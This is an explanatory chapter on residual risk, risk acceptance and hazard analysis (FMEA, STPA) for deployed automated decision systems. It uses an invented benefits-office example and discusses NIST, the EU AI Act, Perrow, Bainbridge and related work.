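# Managing the unintended consequences of deployed automated systems: risk acceptance and oversight

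## What residual risk is, and the steps in managing it

Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has taken measures to remove or reduce it. An automated system that makes many decisions will almost always leave some residual risk, because it will get some of those decisions wrong. An organisation that deploys such a system has to find out what could go wrong, judge how much harm will remain, decide whether that is tolerable, and monitor the system afterwards.

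As an invented example, a benefits office receives 200,000 applications a year, or 4,000 a week over 50 working weeks, and lets an AI system decide them. The system refuses 20% of the applications, which is 800 a week or 40,000 a year. Some of the people it refuses were entitled to the money. These wrongful refusals are the harm the office wants to limit, and it allows at most 40 a year to stand uncorrected. A refusal that a caseworker overturns, or that the office corrects after an appeal, does not count towards the 40, though the applicant may have waited weeks for the money.

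Forty in 40,000 is one refusal in 1,000, and less than one a week. The system will also pay some people who do not qualify, which costs the office money, but the example leaves that aside. The only sure way to keep to a limit of zero is to refuse nobody. In its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly argues that trying to eliminate AI risk entirely can be counterproductive, because some failures will happen anyway and the attempt uses up resources that more serious risks need.

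### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a condition or a system behaviour that can lead to harm. If the system misreads the payslips of people who work irregular hours and treats one good month as steady income, that is a hazard. The harm occurs when an entitled applicant receives a refusal and cannot pay the rent. A hazard can exist for months without hurting anyone, if no such person applies or a caseworker happens to catch each error, so staff have a chance to find it before it causes harm.

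The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). NIST defines it in nearly the same way but includes good consequences as well as bad. An office that counts harms can easily lose sight of their severity. Forty wrongful refusals of somebody's only income are much more serious than the same number of wrongful refusals of a small one-off grant. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a training text on data protection, treats both likelihood and severity as speculative until the event has happened, and as useful mainly for judging how much effort prevention deserves.

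NIST defines residual risk as the risk remaining after "risk treatment", a definition it takes from ISO Guide 73, an international vocabulary of risk management. Treatment means reducing a risk, transferring it to someone else, avoiding it or accepting it. Elsewhere in the same framework, NIST describes residual risk as the sum of all unmitigated risks, which would include risks that nobody has treated because nobody has noticed them. This wider definition suits the benefits office better, because an applicant loses just as much to a fault that staff never listed as to one they worked on, and the limit of 40 applies to both.

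The people who accept a residual risk often don't bear it themselves. Managers at the office sign the decision to accept the risk, but the errors affect applicants, who never use the system and may not know it exists.

Responsibility is also divided between the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. Here a software company is the provider and the benefits office is the deployer. Under the AI Act's definitions, an office that built its own system and ran it under its own name would be both.

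The division matters because each side sees a different part of the risk. According to NIST, developers often do not know how customers will use a system, and deployers may not realise that their use carries risks the developer never considered. The two may also measure risk differently. The AI Act deals with part of this problem through the "intended purpose", the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If the company sold its system to sort applications for caseworkers, and the office lets it issue refusals, the office is using it outside its intended purpose. The office may then learn little about the refusals from the provider's test results. The Act calls such a departure "reasonably foreseeable misuse" if the provider could have predicted it from ordinary human behaviour.

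### Foreseen and unforeseen effects

An unintended consequence is an effect that the person acting did not aim at, whether or not they foresaw it. An unanticipated consequence is one they also did not foresee. Social scientists have long used the two terms as synonyms, and people who explain a harm as an "unintended consequence" often give the impression that nobody foresaw it. Combining the two distinctions gives four possibilities, but only three can occur, because an effect cannot be intended without being foreseen.

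| | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| **Anticipated** | The aim of the action. A drug relieves pain; the office decides applications faster. | A side effect foreseen in advance. The drug causes nausea; the system refuses some entitled people. |
| **Unanticipated** | Empty. Nobody can aim at an effect without foreseeing it. | A surprise. The drug turns out to damage an organ; entitled people stop applying because they distrust the system. |

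The side effects of a drug are a clear example of effects that are unintended but anticipated. A doctor who prescribes the drug does not want them, but knows they may occur and weighs them against the good the drug should do. This weighing is usually routine. The benefits office is in the same position when it switches on its system, because it wants no wrongful refusals but knows there will be some.

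Treating "unintended" as a synonym for "unforeseen" hides the fact that somebody made a choice. Performance targets in public bodies are a familiar example. Handbooks have warned for decades that staff will fixate on whatever the target measures and neglect the rest. A manager who sets a target and gets that result can truthfully call it unintended, but hardly unforeseen. More likely, the manager expected some of it and thought the gain in efficiency justified it. Treating the result as a surprise lets the manager plead ignorance instead of answering for the decision.

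Philosophers have long disputed how far a lack of intention excuses harm. The principle of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, permits an act with a foreseen bad effect on four conditions: the act is not wrong in itself, the person intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the reason for allowing the bad effect is serious enough. Some philosophers doubt that the difference between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it matters as much as the principle assumes. But even under the principle, not intending the harm meets only one of the four conditions, and the benefits office would still owe its applicants a reason in proportion to the harm.

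Effects can move from the bottom row of the table to the top. Hazard analysis, the organised search for what could go wrong, moves some of them before the system starts, and monitoring moves others later. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System* warns that organisations will probably learn of some risks only after the system has harmed someone. Even if nobody could have foreseen a harm the first time, an organisation that lets it recur can no longer claim that it was unforeseeable.

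The office can accept effects one by one only if it has anticipated them. It can record that the system misreads irregular payslips, how many wrongful refusals it expects as a result, and that it will tolerate them for the sake of faster decisions. For faults it has not thought of, it can accept only a general allowance for harm. The limit of 40 provides one because it applies to all wrongful refusals, whatever their cause, so a careful office would want its known hazards to cause well under 40.

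This kind of allowance covers unknown causes of a known harm, but it can miss other harms entirely. If entitled people stop applying because they distrust the system, the office has no refusals to count, and the year's figures may even improve. In a 1936 essay, the sociologist Robert K. Merton traced unforeseen effects to causes such as ignorance and error, which no numerical limit removes.

### The steps, and how they lead back

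Managing residual risk takes seven steps. They follow the natural order for a first deployment, but at almost any step the office may have to return to an earlier one.

| Step | What the office does | What sends it back, and where |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Lists the hazards that could lead to a wrongful refusal | This is the starting point, to which later steps return |
| Estimate | Works out how many wrongful refusals a year would stand uncorrected | Test cases fail for a reason that is not on the list: back to identifying |
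| Decide | Compares the estimate with the limit of 40 and records a decision | A new safeguard brings hazards of its own: back to identifying |
| Assign | Names the people who will watch the system, and gives them time and powers | The staff whose checks the estimate relied on are not available: back to estimating |
| Oversee | Checks refusals and counts errors while the system runs | Real counts differ from the forecast: back to estimating |
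| Intervene | Overturns a refusal, restricts the system or stops it | The failure has an unfamiliar cause: back to identifying |
| Revise | Changes the system, its use or the terms of the decision | The old figures describe a system that has changed: back to estimating and deciding |

The limit of 40 is the office's acceptance criterion, a rule set beforehand for judging whether a residual risk is acceptable. If the answer in the third step is yes, the result is a risk acceptance, a recorded decision by someone with the authority to make it to operate the system despite the remaining risk. An office that switches the system on without recording such a decision still runs the risk, but nobody has accepted it in this sense, and it will be hard to establish later what anyone knew.

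The loops are easy to neglect because the risk can grow even when the system has not changed. Suppose the system meets the limit exactly, with 40 uncorrected wrongful refusals a year, and a recession then doubles the number of applications to 400,000. If the error rate and the share of errors corrected stay the same, uncorrected wrongful refusals rise to 80 a year, twice the limit, and an office that estimated the risk only once, before launch, would miss the increase. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System* has a similar case, in which an error level that is tolerable at a thousand outputs a day becomes intolerable at a million.

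Intervening also has consequences. If the office stops the system, 4,000 applications still arrive every week, and without a fallback (a safe state or manual procedure that takes over), a growing backlog replaces the wrongful refusals. Revising can take less work than it sounds. The training text gives the hypothetical example of a university whose system forecasts results badly for students from unusual backgrounds. The university could leave the software alone and have staff make those few forecasts by hand. The benefits office could do the same with irregular payslips, provided someone works out how many there are and who will read them.

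### The NIST framework and the EU AI Act

The NIST framework, one of two documents that recur throughout this field, is voluntary and applies to any sector. It divides the work into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and accountability; Map establishes the context and identifies risks; Measure tests the system and tracks risks, including unanticipated ones; and Manage covers responses, such as accepting a risk, recovering from a previously unknown one, or deactivating a system that misbehaves. Of the steps in managing residual risk, assigning people falls mostly under Govern, identifying under Map, estimating under Measure, and much of the rest under Manage. NIST expects users to move back and forth between the functions rather than follow a fixed sequence. The framework doesn't set a tolerable level of risk, so it could help the benefits office keep to its limit of 40 but can't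 be used to decide whether 40 is the right number.

NIST released the framework in January 2023 and is now revising it, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The revision is partly political. According to a notice on the online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House told the agency in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction affects a category on workforce diversity under Govern, but not the definitions of risk and residual risk.

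The EU AI Act, a binding law in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems into categories by risk and attaches duties to each, so the legislator, not the benefits office, decides how dangerous a type of use is. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance confirms that systems that decide who is eligible for essential public benefits are high-risk, so a benefits office in the EU would fall under the strictest rules short of a ban. Providers of high-risk systems must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and estimate those that arise in proper use and in foreseeable misuse. Because the initial list will be incomplete, they must also evaluate other risks that come to light in data collected after release. The Act also requires that the residual risk be acceptable and that people be able to oversee the system.

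These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk, including public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. Data protection law already requires the office to address the risks that its processing of personal data creates for applicants.

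Older systems get more time to comply. If the first unit of a model was lawfully on the market or in service before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules apply to that model only once its design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A benefits office that runs such a model unaltered could therefore wait until then, but if the provider significantly changed the design in 2028, perhaps to reduce wrongful refusals, the full set of duties would apply two years earlier.

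## Whether unintended consequences can be avoided

People who call unintended consequences inevitable may mean that some unintended effect will always occur, that nobody could have prevented a particular effect, or that preventing all such effects would not be worthwhile. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the others. For example, a manager at a benefits office can easily show that a system that refuses 40,000 people a year will refuse some of them wrongly. This does not show that nobody could have fixed the system's misreading of irregular payslips, or that it was not worth fixing.

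The office's own figures strongly support the view that some errors are certain to occur. Its limit allows one refusal in 1,000 to be wrong and stay uncorrected. If each of its 40,000 refusals a year carried that chance independently, the chance of a year without such an error would be about four in a billion billion (0.999 to the power of 40,000). If the office made the system forty times more accurate, so that it averaged one such error a year, the chance of at least one in a given year would still be 63%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require an error rate of about one in four million refusals. Real errors are not independent, because one fault can affect hundreds of similar applicants, so error-free years and very bad years are both likelier than this calculation suggests. Even so, each error has a cause that staff might have found.

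### Merton's five causes

The best-known list of reasons why people fail to foresee the effects of their actions is the set of five in Robert K. Merton's 1936 essay, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*.

| Cause | What Merton meant | How it could arise at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | People act on incomplete knowledge, often because they cannot wait for more | Staff do not know every way in which employers lay out payslips |
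| Error | People misjudge a situation, or repeat a habit that no longer fits it | Managers assume that the checks which caught caseworkers' mistakes will also catch the software's |
| Immediate interest | People want the direct result so much that they ignore what else may follow | The office wants to clear its backlog and does not ask who will handle the appeals |
| Basic values | People feel that their values require the act, so they do not consider its effects | Out of a commitment to equal treatment, the office applies one income test to steady and irregular wages alike |
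| Self-defeating prediction | A public forecast changes the behaviour it describes | The office forecasts short waits, the news attracts more applicants, and the waits grow |

Ignorance makes some unintended consequences certain, because people have to act before they know everything. But Merton also listed immediate interest and basic values as causes, and in those cases people did not look for the consequences. A colleague with no stake in the launch could look for them. Merton's list therefore gives little support to the claim that a particular harm could not have been prevented. He also argued that working out consequences takes time and energy that people need for other things, so a sensible person stops well before the analysis is complete.

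In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert O. Hirschman argued that opponents of reform invoke the "perverse effect", in which an action worsens the problem it was meant to solve, far more often than events justify. He pointed out that many side effects are welcome and that an unwelcome one may cancel only part of the gain. Seat belts may tempt some drivers to go faster, but a great many would have to do so before the belts caused more deaths than they prevented.

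None of this contradicts Merton, who did not think that unforeseen effects had to be bad. But it does mean that expecting side effects is not enough reason to avoid acting. The benefits system could discourage some entitled people from applying and still get money to more people, sooner, than the office did before. The only way to find out is to count how many people receive money and how long they wait for it.

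### Speed and literal goals

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) applied the argument to machines. He rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. Checkers (draughts) programs already learned from the record of earlier games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play they could beat their programmers with tactics the programmers had not foreseen.

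Wiener conceded that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but he worried about the delay, because a machine can finish its task long before anyone has worked out what it was doing. Criticism after that point is as useless as a driver's reaction after the car has hit a wall.

Norbert Wiener warned that a machine pursues its goal as stated. He compared it to the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, whose owner wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed to maximise productivity. The owner could go bankrupt from unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

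Wiener's bottle factory example fits poorly with his argument about speed. Six months is ample time to count bottles, so the owner is ruined by a badly chosen goal and by nobody checking the warehouse. Speed is the problem only where the harm is complete before anyone can look, and Wiener's warning was about machines that people cannot efficiently interfere with once they have started them. Designers can often choose whether a machine is of that kind. For example, they can have a system hold a refusal letter for a day, although they cannot delay a car's braking. Wiener gives good reason to expect surprises from machines that learn, and to be very careful with those that act fast and irreversibly, but he does not show that any particular surprise was unpreventable.

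### The work that automation leaves to people

Slowing a machine down helps only if a competent person is there to check it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation tends to make that person worse at the job. She drew mainly on industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who automate because they think operators are unreliable introduce errors of their own. They also leave operators with the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection.

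Operators who mostly watch an automated system lose the skills they would need to take over, and they have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the work is harder than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later operators could not be expected to have. An organisation also installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, then asks a person to judge whether its decisions are acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, and vigilance experiments gave her reason to doubt that people could stay attentive.

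The benefits office should expect something similar. Its caseworkers used to decide 4,000 applications a week. If they now see only disputed refusals, in a few years the office will, without anyone having planned it, employ caseworkers who have never decided an ordinary case.

Bainbridge thought such effects could be prevented, however. She suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators, and that plants shut themselves down automatically where this is simple and cheap. For failures too fast for people to handle, she wanted a reliable automatic response, however much it cost. Where that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she advised against building the process.

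Most of these remedies are expensive, sometimes in ways a manager would not expect. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training because their operators get so little practice. Bainbridge's paper is better evidence that prevention is expensive than that it is impossible.

### Accidents in complex systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow went further than Bainbridge. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary on a US health agency's website, describes a system as complex when no single operator can immediately foresee what an action will do. It describes a system as tightly coupled when its processes depend on time, which leaves little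 chance to pause once something has started. In systems with both properties, small failures combine in ways that nobody expected and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, though they may be very rare.

Charles Perrow was especially doubtful about safeguards, because each new warning or backup adds complexity and may create a new kind of accident. Princeton University Press, in its description of his book *Normal Accidents*, gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

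The engineer Nancy Leveson, Nicolas Dulac and colleagues agree with Perrow about backups in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). Before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight, managers were falsely reassured by a second O-ring seal behind the first, which contributed to their decision to launch in cold weather. When the first seal failed, it caused the second to fail too.

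They reject much of the rest of Perrow's argument. If he were right, the industries he rated as complex and tightly coupled would have the worst accident records. He put nuclear weapons and aircraft in that group, yet in more than 60 years no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident, and commercial aircraft had a very low accident rate. He rated manufacturing low, although many oil refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. Perrow admitted that he might have judged an industry's complexity partly by how many accidents it had, which would make the argument circular.

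Leveson and her co-authors think that engineers largely choose how complex and tightly coupled a system is, so it is a mistake to treat these properties as facts about an industry. Air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors, limited the handovers between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time. In this view, backups are among the least effective and most costly ways to make a system safe, and removing the hazard is usually better and cheaper. *System safety* (2018) gives the example of nuclear plants, which can store radioactive solutions in containers that nobody can bring close enough together to start a chain reaction.

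The benefits office can loosen its own system in the same way. If it holds each week's refusals for a few days before posting them, 800 letters spoiled by a faulty software update can be stopped before they reach households. However, people wait longer to hear. Leveson and colleagues acknowledge this kind of drawback, noting that simple and loosely coupled designs are often less efficient and may not do the job well enough.

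Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others also responded to Perrow. They studied organisations with long records of safety in dangerous work, which they called high-reliability organisations. In air traffic control and on aircraft carriers, they found deep technical expertise, stable procedures, close attention to small problems and a willingness to let people close to the work make decisions. On a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

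Those records are evidence against the view that dangerous and complicated work must produce frequent accidents, but they are less encouraging for a new AI system. Leveson and colleagues object that the researchers chose organisations for their good records, so the research cannot show that the practices found there caused the safety. The organisations also had nearly complete knowledge of equipment that had changed slowly over decades, and an aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather without much loss. A benefits office with newly bought software lacks that knowledge, and it receives 4,000 applications every week regardless of conditions.

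Aborting a landing is a precaution that can create another hazard. It is almost always safe around an aircraft carrier, where there is usually little traffic. At busy airports, however, pilots who aborted landings have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The pilots were right to abort, and only a change to the runways or procedures could remove the new hazard.

Even after these criticisms, Perrow's theory gives a reason to expect occasional accidents in systems that nobody fully understands, and to be suspicious of safeguards that make those systems harder to understand. It does not show that any particular accident is unavoidable. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a commentary with an aviation example, points out that complexity and tight coupling do not produce accidents by themselves. Jason Collins, in a review titled *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, similarly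 argues that better incentives and competent management could make many of these systems safer, even if accidents never disappear.

### Patches that cause outages

In autumn 2026, a routine safeguard, the software patch, caused trouble at the US National Security Agency. AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that powers websites around the world, and urgent calls for updates followed. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) write in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report, that this security work led to some limited outages and delays.

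On 17 November, the internal network that NSA staff use for classified information went down. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the outage to the PHP patching, after which some systems did not come back up as expected. Several sources gave CBS News the same explanation (*National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*). *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the disruption lasted three days but, according to its sources, did not delay intelligence work.

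One link in this chain is uncertain because Matishak's earlier report, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (2026), left open whether AI or people had found the flaw behind the NSA's patch. Officials have not attributed the outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration in the same month to this patching, so those outages are not part of the chain.

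Nobody intended the NSA outage, but system administrators know that patches can break things, so the general risk was foreseeable. An organisation can reduce that risk by testing the patch on a copy of the system, or on a few machines, before installing it everywhere. Nothing in Clayton's explanation suggests that such measures could not have prevented this outage.

However, a security flaw stays open while its patch is being tested. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report a warning from Google that attackers use AI to analyse patches, identify the flaws they repair and exploit those flaws. An organisation that delays a patch to test it therefore risks a break-in, but rushing the patch risks an outage. The organisation can reduce either risk, but some measures that reduce one increase the other. This trade-off is a stronger argument about the drawbacks of prevention than the expense of testing.

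### Whether full alignment is impossible

In *Acceptable Misalignment*, Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that full alignment, a complete match between a system's behaviour and human values, is impossible in theory as well as in practice, so incidents of misalignment will keep occurring. They focus on robots that keep learning while in use and can acquire skills their designers did not anticipate, and leave systems based on large language models to future work.

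The paper discusses two routes to alignment. One is to create a machine that is a moral agent in its own right and chooses to act by moral standards. The paper expresses doubt that anyone can do this, partly because it may require something like consciousness, and adds that such a machine might not share our values anyway.

The other route is to give the machine a set of values, and here van Lier and colleagues see four difficulties:

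- Somebody has to choose the values, and cannot consult everyone.
- A short list leaves a lot to interpretation, while a longer one may contain conflicts.
- Values change over time.
- It is doubtful whether anyone can teach or encode values with all their exceptions and background assumptions.

These difficulties are real, but they do not fully support the conclusion. Most are only possibilities, such as that the people who choose might not represent every view, or that values might change before anyone updates the machine. They show that nobody can guarantee perfection, but not that perfection is impossible. Disagreement is the best candidate for showing impossibility, because no behaviour will satisfy two people who want incompatible things from a robot.

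The same is true of a judge, a law or a caseworker, and the argument doesn't show how often the robot will do harm or how bad the harm will be. A robot that departs from some people's values only in trivial ways is imperfectly aligned but may be quite tolerable. The argument also doesn't show that any given incident was unpreventable, since more training, narrower limits or keeping the robot out of that setting might have prevented it. It shows only that perfection is out of reach, and Merton had already reached roughly the same conclusion in his argument from ignorance.

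This matters even less for the benefits office, where the law settles most questions about who is entitled. When an entitled person with irregular payslips is refused, the cause is a misread document, not a dispute about values. In any case, Van Lier and her co-authors set conditions that a remaining risk must meet before it counts as acceptable, so they do not treat inevitability as an excuse.

### What a software proof rules out

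Engineers can rule out some faults through formal verification, in which they prove mathematically that a program meets a written specification and a computer checks the proof. The proof covers every input within its stated range, while testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. The method has long been too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

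If engineers prove that a program which does only one thing at a time cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, even unusual inputs within that size cannot cause such a crash.

A proof like this shows that some unintended effects can be ruled out completely. If such proofs became much cheaper to write, an organisation that had rejected them as too expensive would have to reconsider.

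As worded, the result does not cover larger inputs, programs that do several things at once, or programs that run without a memory error but give the wrong answer. A proof of this kind also takes its specification as given, so a program proved correct will still do the wrong thing if the engineers specified the wrong thing.

Leveson and colleagues describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose legs, software and engines all worked as specified. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, as engineers expected. The onboard software treated the signals as a landing, in line with what its programmers had been told, and shut down the engines too early. A correct proof that the software met its requirements would not have prevented the crash, because nobody had accounted for how the parts would interact.

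A programmer at the benefits office might prove that the system never refuses anyone whose recorded income is below the legal threshold. The proof would still hold if the system had misread a payslip and recorded the wrong income. To prove that the system also reads payslips correctly, someone would have to define a correct reading mathematically for every payslip an employer might issue, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that.

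### The human process as the comparison

Merton was writing about people, and his causes apply to caseworkers as much as to the system that replaces them. Caseworkers also misread payslips, follow outdated habits and refuse eligible applicants, so switching the system off would not eliminate wrongful refusals. If caseworkers would have left more than 40 wrongful refusals uncorrected in a year, going back to them would harm more people than running the system at its limit. A manual process can also keep applicants waiting for money they need now. Leveson and colleagues describe a similar choice in healthcare, where a treatment has side effects but going without it is also dangerous.

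The comparison depends on how errors are distributed and corrected, as well as on their total. One caseworker's misunderstanding affects only that caseworker's files, and a colleague may decide a similar case correctly. A fault in the system can affect everyone with the same kind of payslip every week, so most of the 40 errors may fall on one group of workers. However, the office may be able to fix such a fault for everyone with a single correction. The office can compare the system with its caseworkers only if it knows how often the caseworkers were wrong, which it may never have measured.

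### Which claims hold

A system that makes thousands of decisions about people will almost certainly have some unintended effects. But this fact alone is almost useless to someone judging a deployment, because it is as true of an office with four uncorrected wrongful refusals a year as of one with 4,000.

Staff can often prevent an unintended effect once they have identified the hazard, by designing it out, slowing the process down, handling the affected cases by hand or deciding not to deploy. An effect may be unavoidable if nobody could have foreseen it with the knowledge they had, or if it unfolded too fast for anyone to stop. Anyone who claims that a particular harm was unavoidable has to show that one of these conditions applied, and that a different design would not have helped.

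Preventing every unintended effect is usually not worthwhile, because precautions take money and time and some create new hazards. This judgement applies to one system at one time, and can change if a method that takes less money or time becomes available. Even when preventing every error is not worthwhile, preventing some of them may be. For example, an office may be wrong to ignore mistakes involving irregular payslips if a caseworker could catch most of them in a few hours a week.

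## Finding out what could go wrong before deployment

Safety engineers have two well-known methods for finding hazards before a system is running. Engineers using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examine each part of the system and work out how it could fail. With system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they start from the harm and identify the decisions or commands that could lead to it. The benefits office could use either method or both before it lets an AI system refuse anyone.

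### Failure mode and effects analysis

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, divide FMEA into five steps:

1. Divide the system into parts.
2. State what each part is supposed to do.
3. List the ways each part could fail, with the cause and effect of each failure.
4. Score the failures and rank them.
5. Choose measures to prevent the failures or limit their effects.

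One part of the office's system reads payslips to work out an applicant's monthly income. It could misread irregular payslips, perhaps because the provider trained it mostly on the payslips of salaried staff. This error would lead to a wrongful refusal.

Analysts usually rank the failures by scoring each one for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplying the scores to get a "risk priority number". With scores from 1 to 5, the number ranges from 1 to 125. If the office scored the payslip fault 4, 3 and 4, the result would be 48. A printer fault that delays letters might get 2 × 3 × 1 = 6, so the office could fix it later.

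The number is only a rough guide. A catastrophic but very rare failure (5 × 1 × 4) scores 20, the same as a frequent one with no impact (1 × 5 × 4). The detection scale can also cause confusion. The one Sulaman and colleagues describe gives 5 to faults that existing checks will very probably catch, which would move the least worrying faults up the list.

### System-theoretic process analysis

Engineers use FMEA to find parts that could fail, but some accidents, like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, happen when every part works as specified. They developed STPA to find the causes of these accidents too.

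Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide the method into four steps:

1. **Name the losses and hazards.** A loss is anything the people affected would find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions.
2. **Draw the control structure.** This is a diagram of who or what gives commands, who or what carries them out, and what information comes back. Each controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a picture of the situation that may be wrong.
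3. **List the unsafe control actions.** For each command, analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. **Trace the causes.** These include missing or late information, a bad decision rule, and a correct command that nobody carries out.

For each unsafe action, analysts then write a requirement that forbids it. They list an unsafe action even if a safeguard should catch it, because the safeguard may fail.

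Leveson and Thomas call the list of four kinds of unsafe action provably complete, but analysts still have to think of the circumstances in which a command would be unsafe, and they can miss some.

### A short STPA of the benefits office

The loss is an entitled person going without money they need, and the hazard is a wrongful refusal that is not overturned. The AI system is a controller with two commands, pay and refuse, and it chooses between them based on its records of the applicant's income and documents. Caseworkers can overturn its refusals, and they learn about mistakes mainly from appeals. Managers set the rules for both the AI system and the caseworkers, and can stop the system.

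| Unsafe action | How it could happen | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The system refuses someone whose income is below the legal threshold | It misreads irregular payslips | The system must pass applications with irregular payslips to a caseworker |
| A caseworker does not overturn a wrongful refusal | The applicant never appeals, so no caseworker opens the file | Caseworkers must regularly check a sample of refusals that nobody has disputed |
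| The system refuses too early because a payslip is missing | The payslip has arrived but is waiting for someone to scan it | The system must not refuse until the post room confirms that it has scanned everything received by the deadline |

The sample would correct only the refusals in it, but it would tell the office about mistakes that it cannot learn of from appeals.

In the case of the missing payslip, every component works as designed. Suppose the system sends a letter requesting a payslip and refuses the application if none is on record after 14 days. The post room has a target of scanning letters within ten working days, or 14 calendar days. An applicant's payslip arrives on day 5, and the post room scans it on day 19, five days after the refusal. The system followed its rule, the post room met its target, and the applicant sent the payslip as requested. An FMEA that compared each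 part with its own specification could easily find nothing wrong.

### Which method finds more

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found all the causes of accidents that older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. They developed the method, so independent comparisons are stronger evidence. Teikari (2014), in a review concerned with nuclear plant control systems, reported that in some systems STPA had found faults that traditional methods had missed.

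Sulaman and colleagues got a more even result when they applied both methods to a car system that warns of collisions and brakes automatically. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. By the paper's count, both methods found 13 of the same hazards, FMEA alone found 8, and STPA alone found 9. The paper's item-by-item list shows 11 that only STPA found, because two of STPA's broader hazards each match two from the FMEA. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for communication failures between parts. Neither method found any hazards from human error, perhaps because the driver had little to do.

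The comparison covered one system, and a different person applied each method, so some of the difference may come from the analysts. Even so, STPA missed eight hazards, which contradicts the claim that it finds everything the older methods do. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) also treats the two methods as complementary.

FMEA is the better choice when a part has a settled design and a clear job, as the payslip reader does, or when staff need a ranking to decide what to fix first. STPA, which has no ranking step, is more useful when the danger comes from how people, software and organisations work together. Analysts can also start it before the design is settled. The office could begin with STPA, then use FMEA on the parts that matter most for its requirements.

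### Misuse, changed behaviour and people outside the system

Neither method will find much if analysts assume that everyone will use the system as its designers intended. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three AI systems: a tool to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a program to set insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. It found that an advisory tool can become the controller in practice. If a hospital requires doctors to follow the sepsis alerts, the tool in effect makes decisions that the doctors are supposed to make.

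They also found hazards from users who misunderstand what a tool can do, and from updates or new uses that outpace the safeguards. Standard STPA does not usually consider hazards from updates or new uses, because it deals with systems whose abilities are fixed. One researcher did most of the analysis, then checked the hazards against published work and with experts. The study therefore shows which hazards STPA can identify, but not how often they occur.

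People also change their behaviour once a system exists. Leveson and Thomas describe an airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Its pilots expected the thrust reversers to deploy as they always did, so they quickly applied high engine power to slow the aircraft. But the reversers stayed shut because the landing had been too soft to trigger the switches that detect weight on the wheels, and the aircraft sped up and hit an embankment.

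At the benefits office, advisers may learn which payslips the system accepts and tell their clients to send only those. Caseworkers may stop reading a file closely once they know the system has already processed it. Analysts can look for such changes by considering what each group would gain by acting differently, and by asking the advisers and caseworkers themselves.

Some people affected by an automated system may never use it. In Washington state, a car rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved while the engine was off. When the cars travelled on ferries, the movement of the water set off the device, and the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived, along with passengers who had never rented a car.

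The harm from a benefits refusal could spread similarly if another department took the refusal as proof of a good income and ended a child's free school meals. Analysts using STPA can include this harm if they count the child among the people affected when they name the losses. The office can control which decisions it shares and whether it sends a correction when it overturns one, even though it does not run the school meals.

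### Recent work on AI systems and agents

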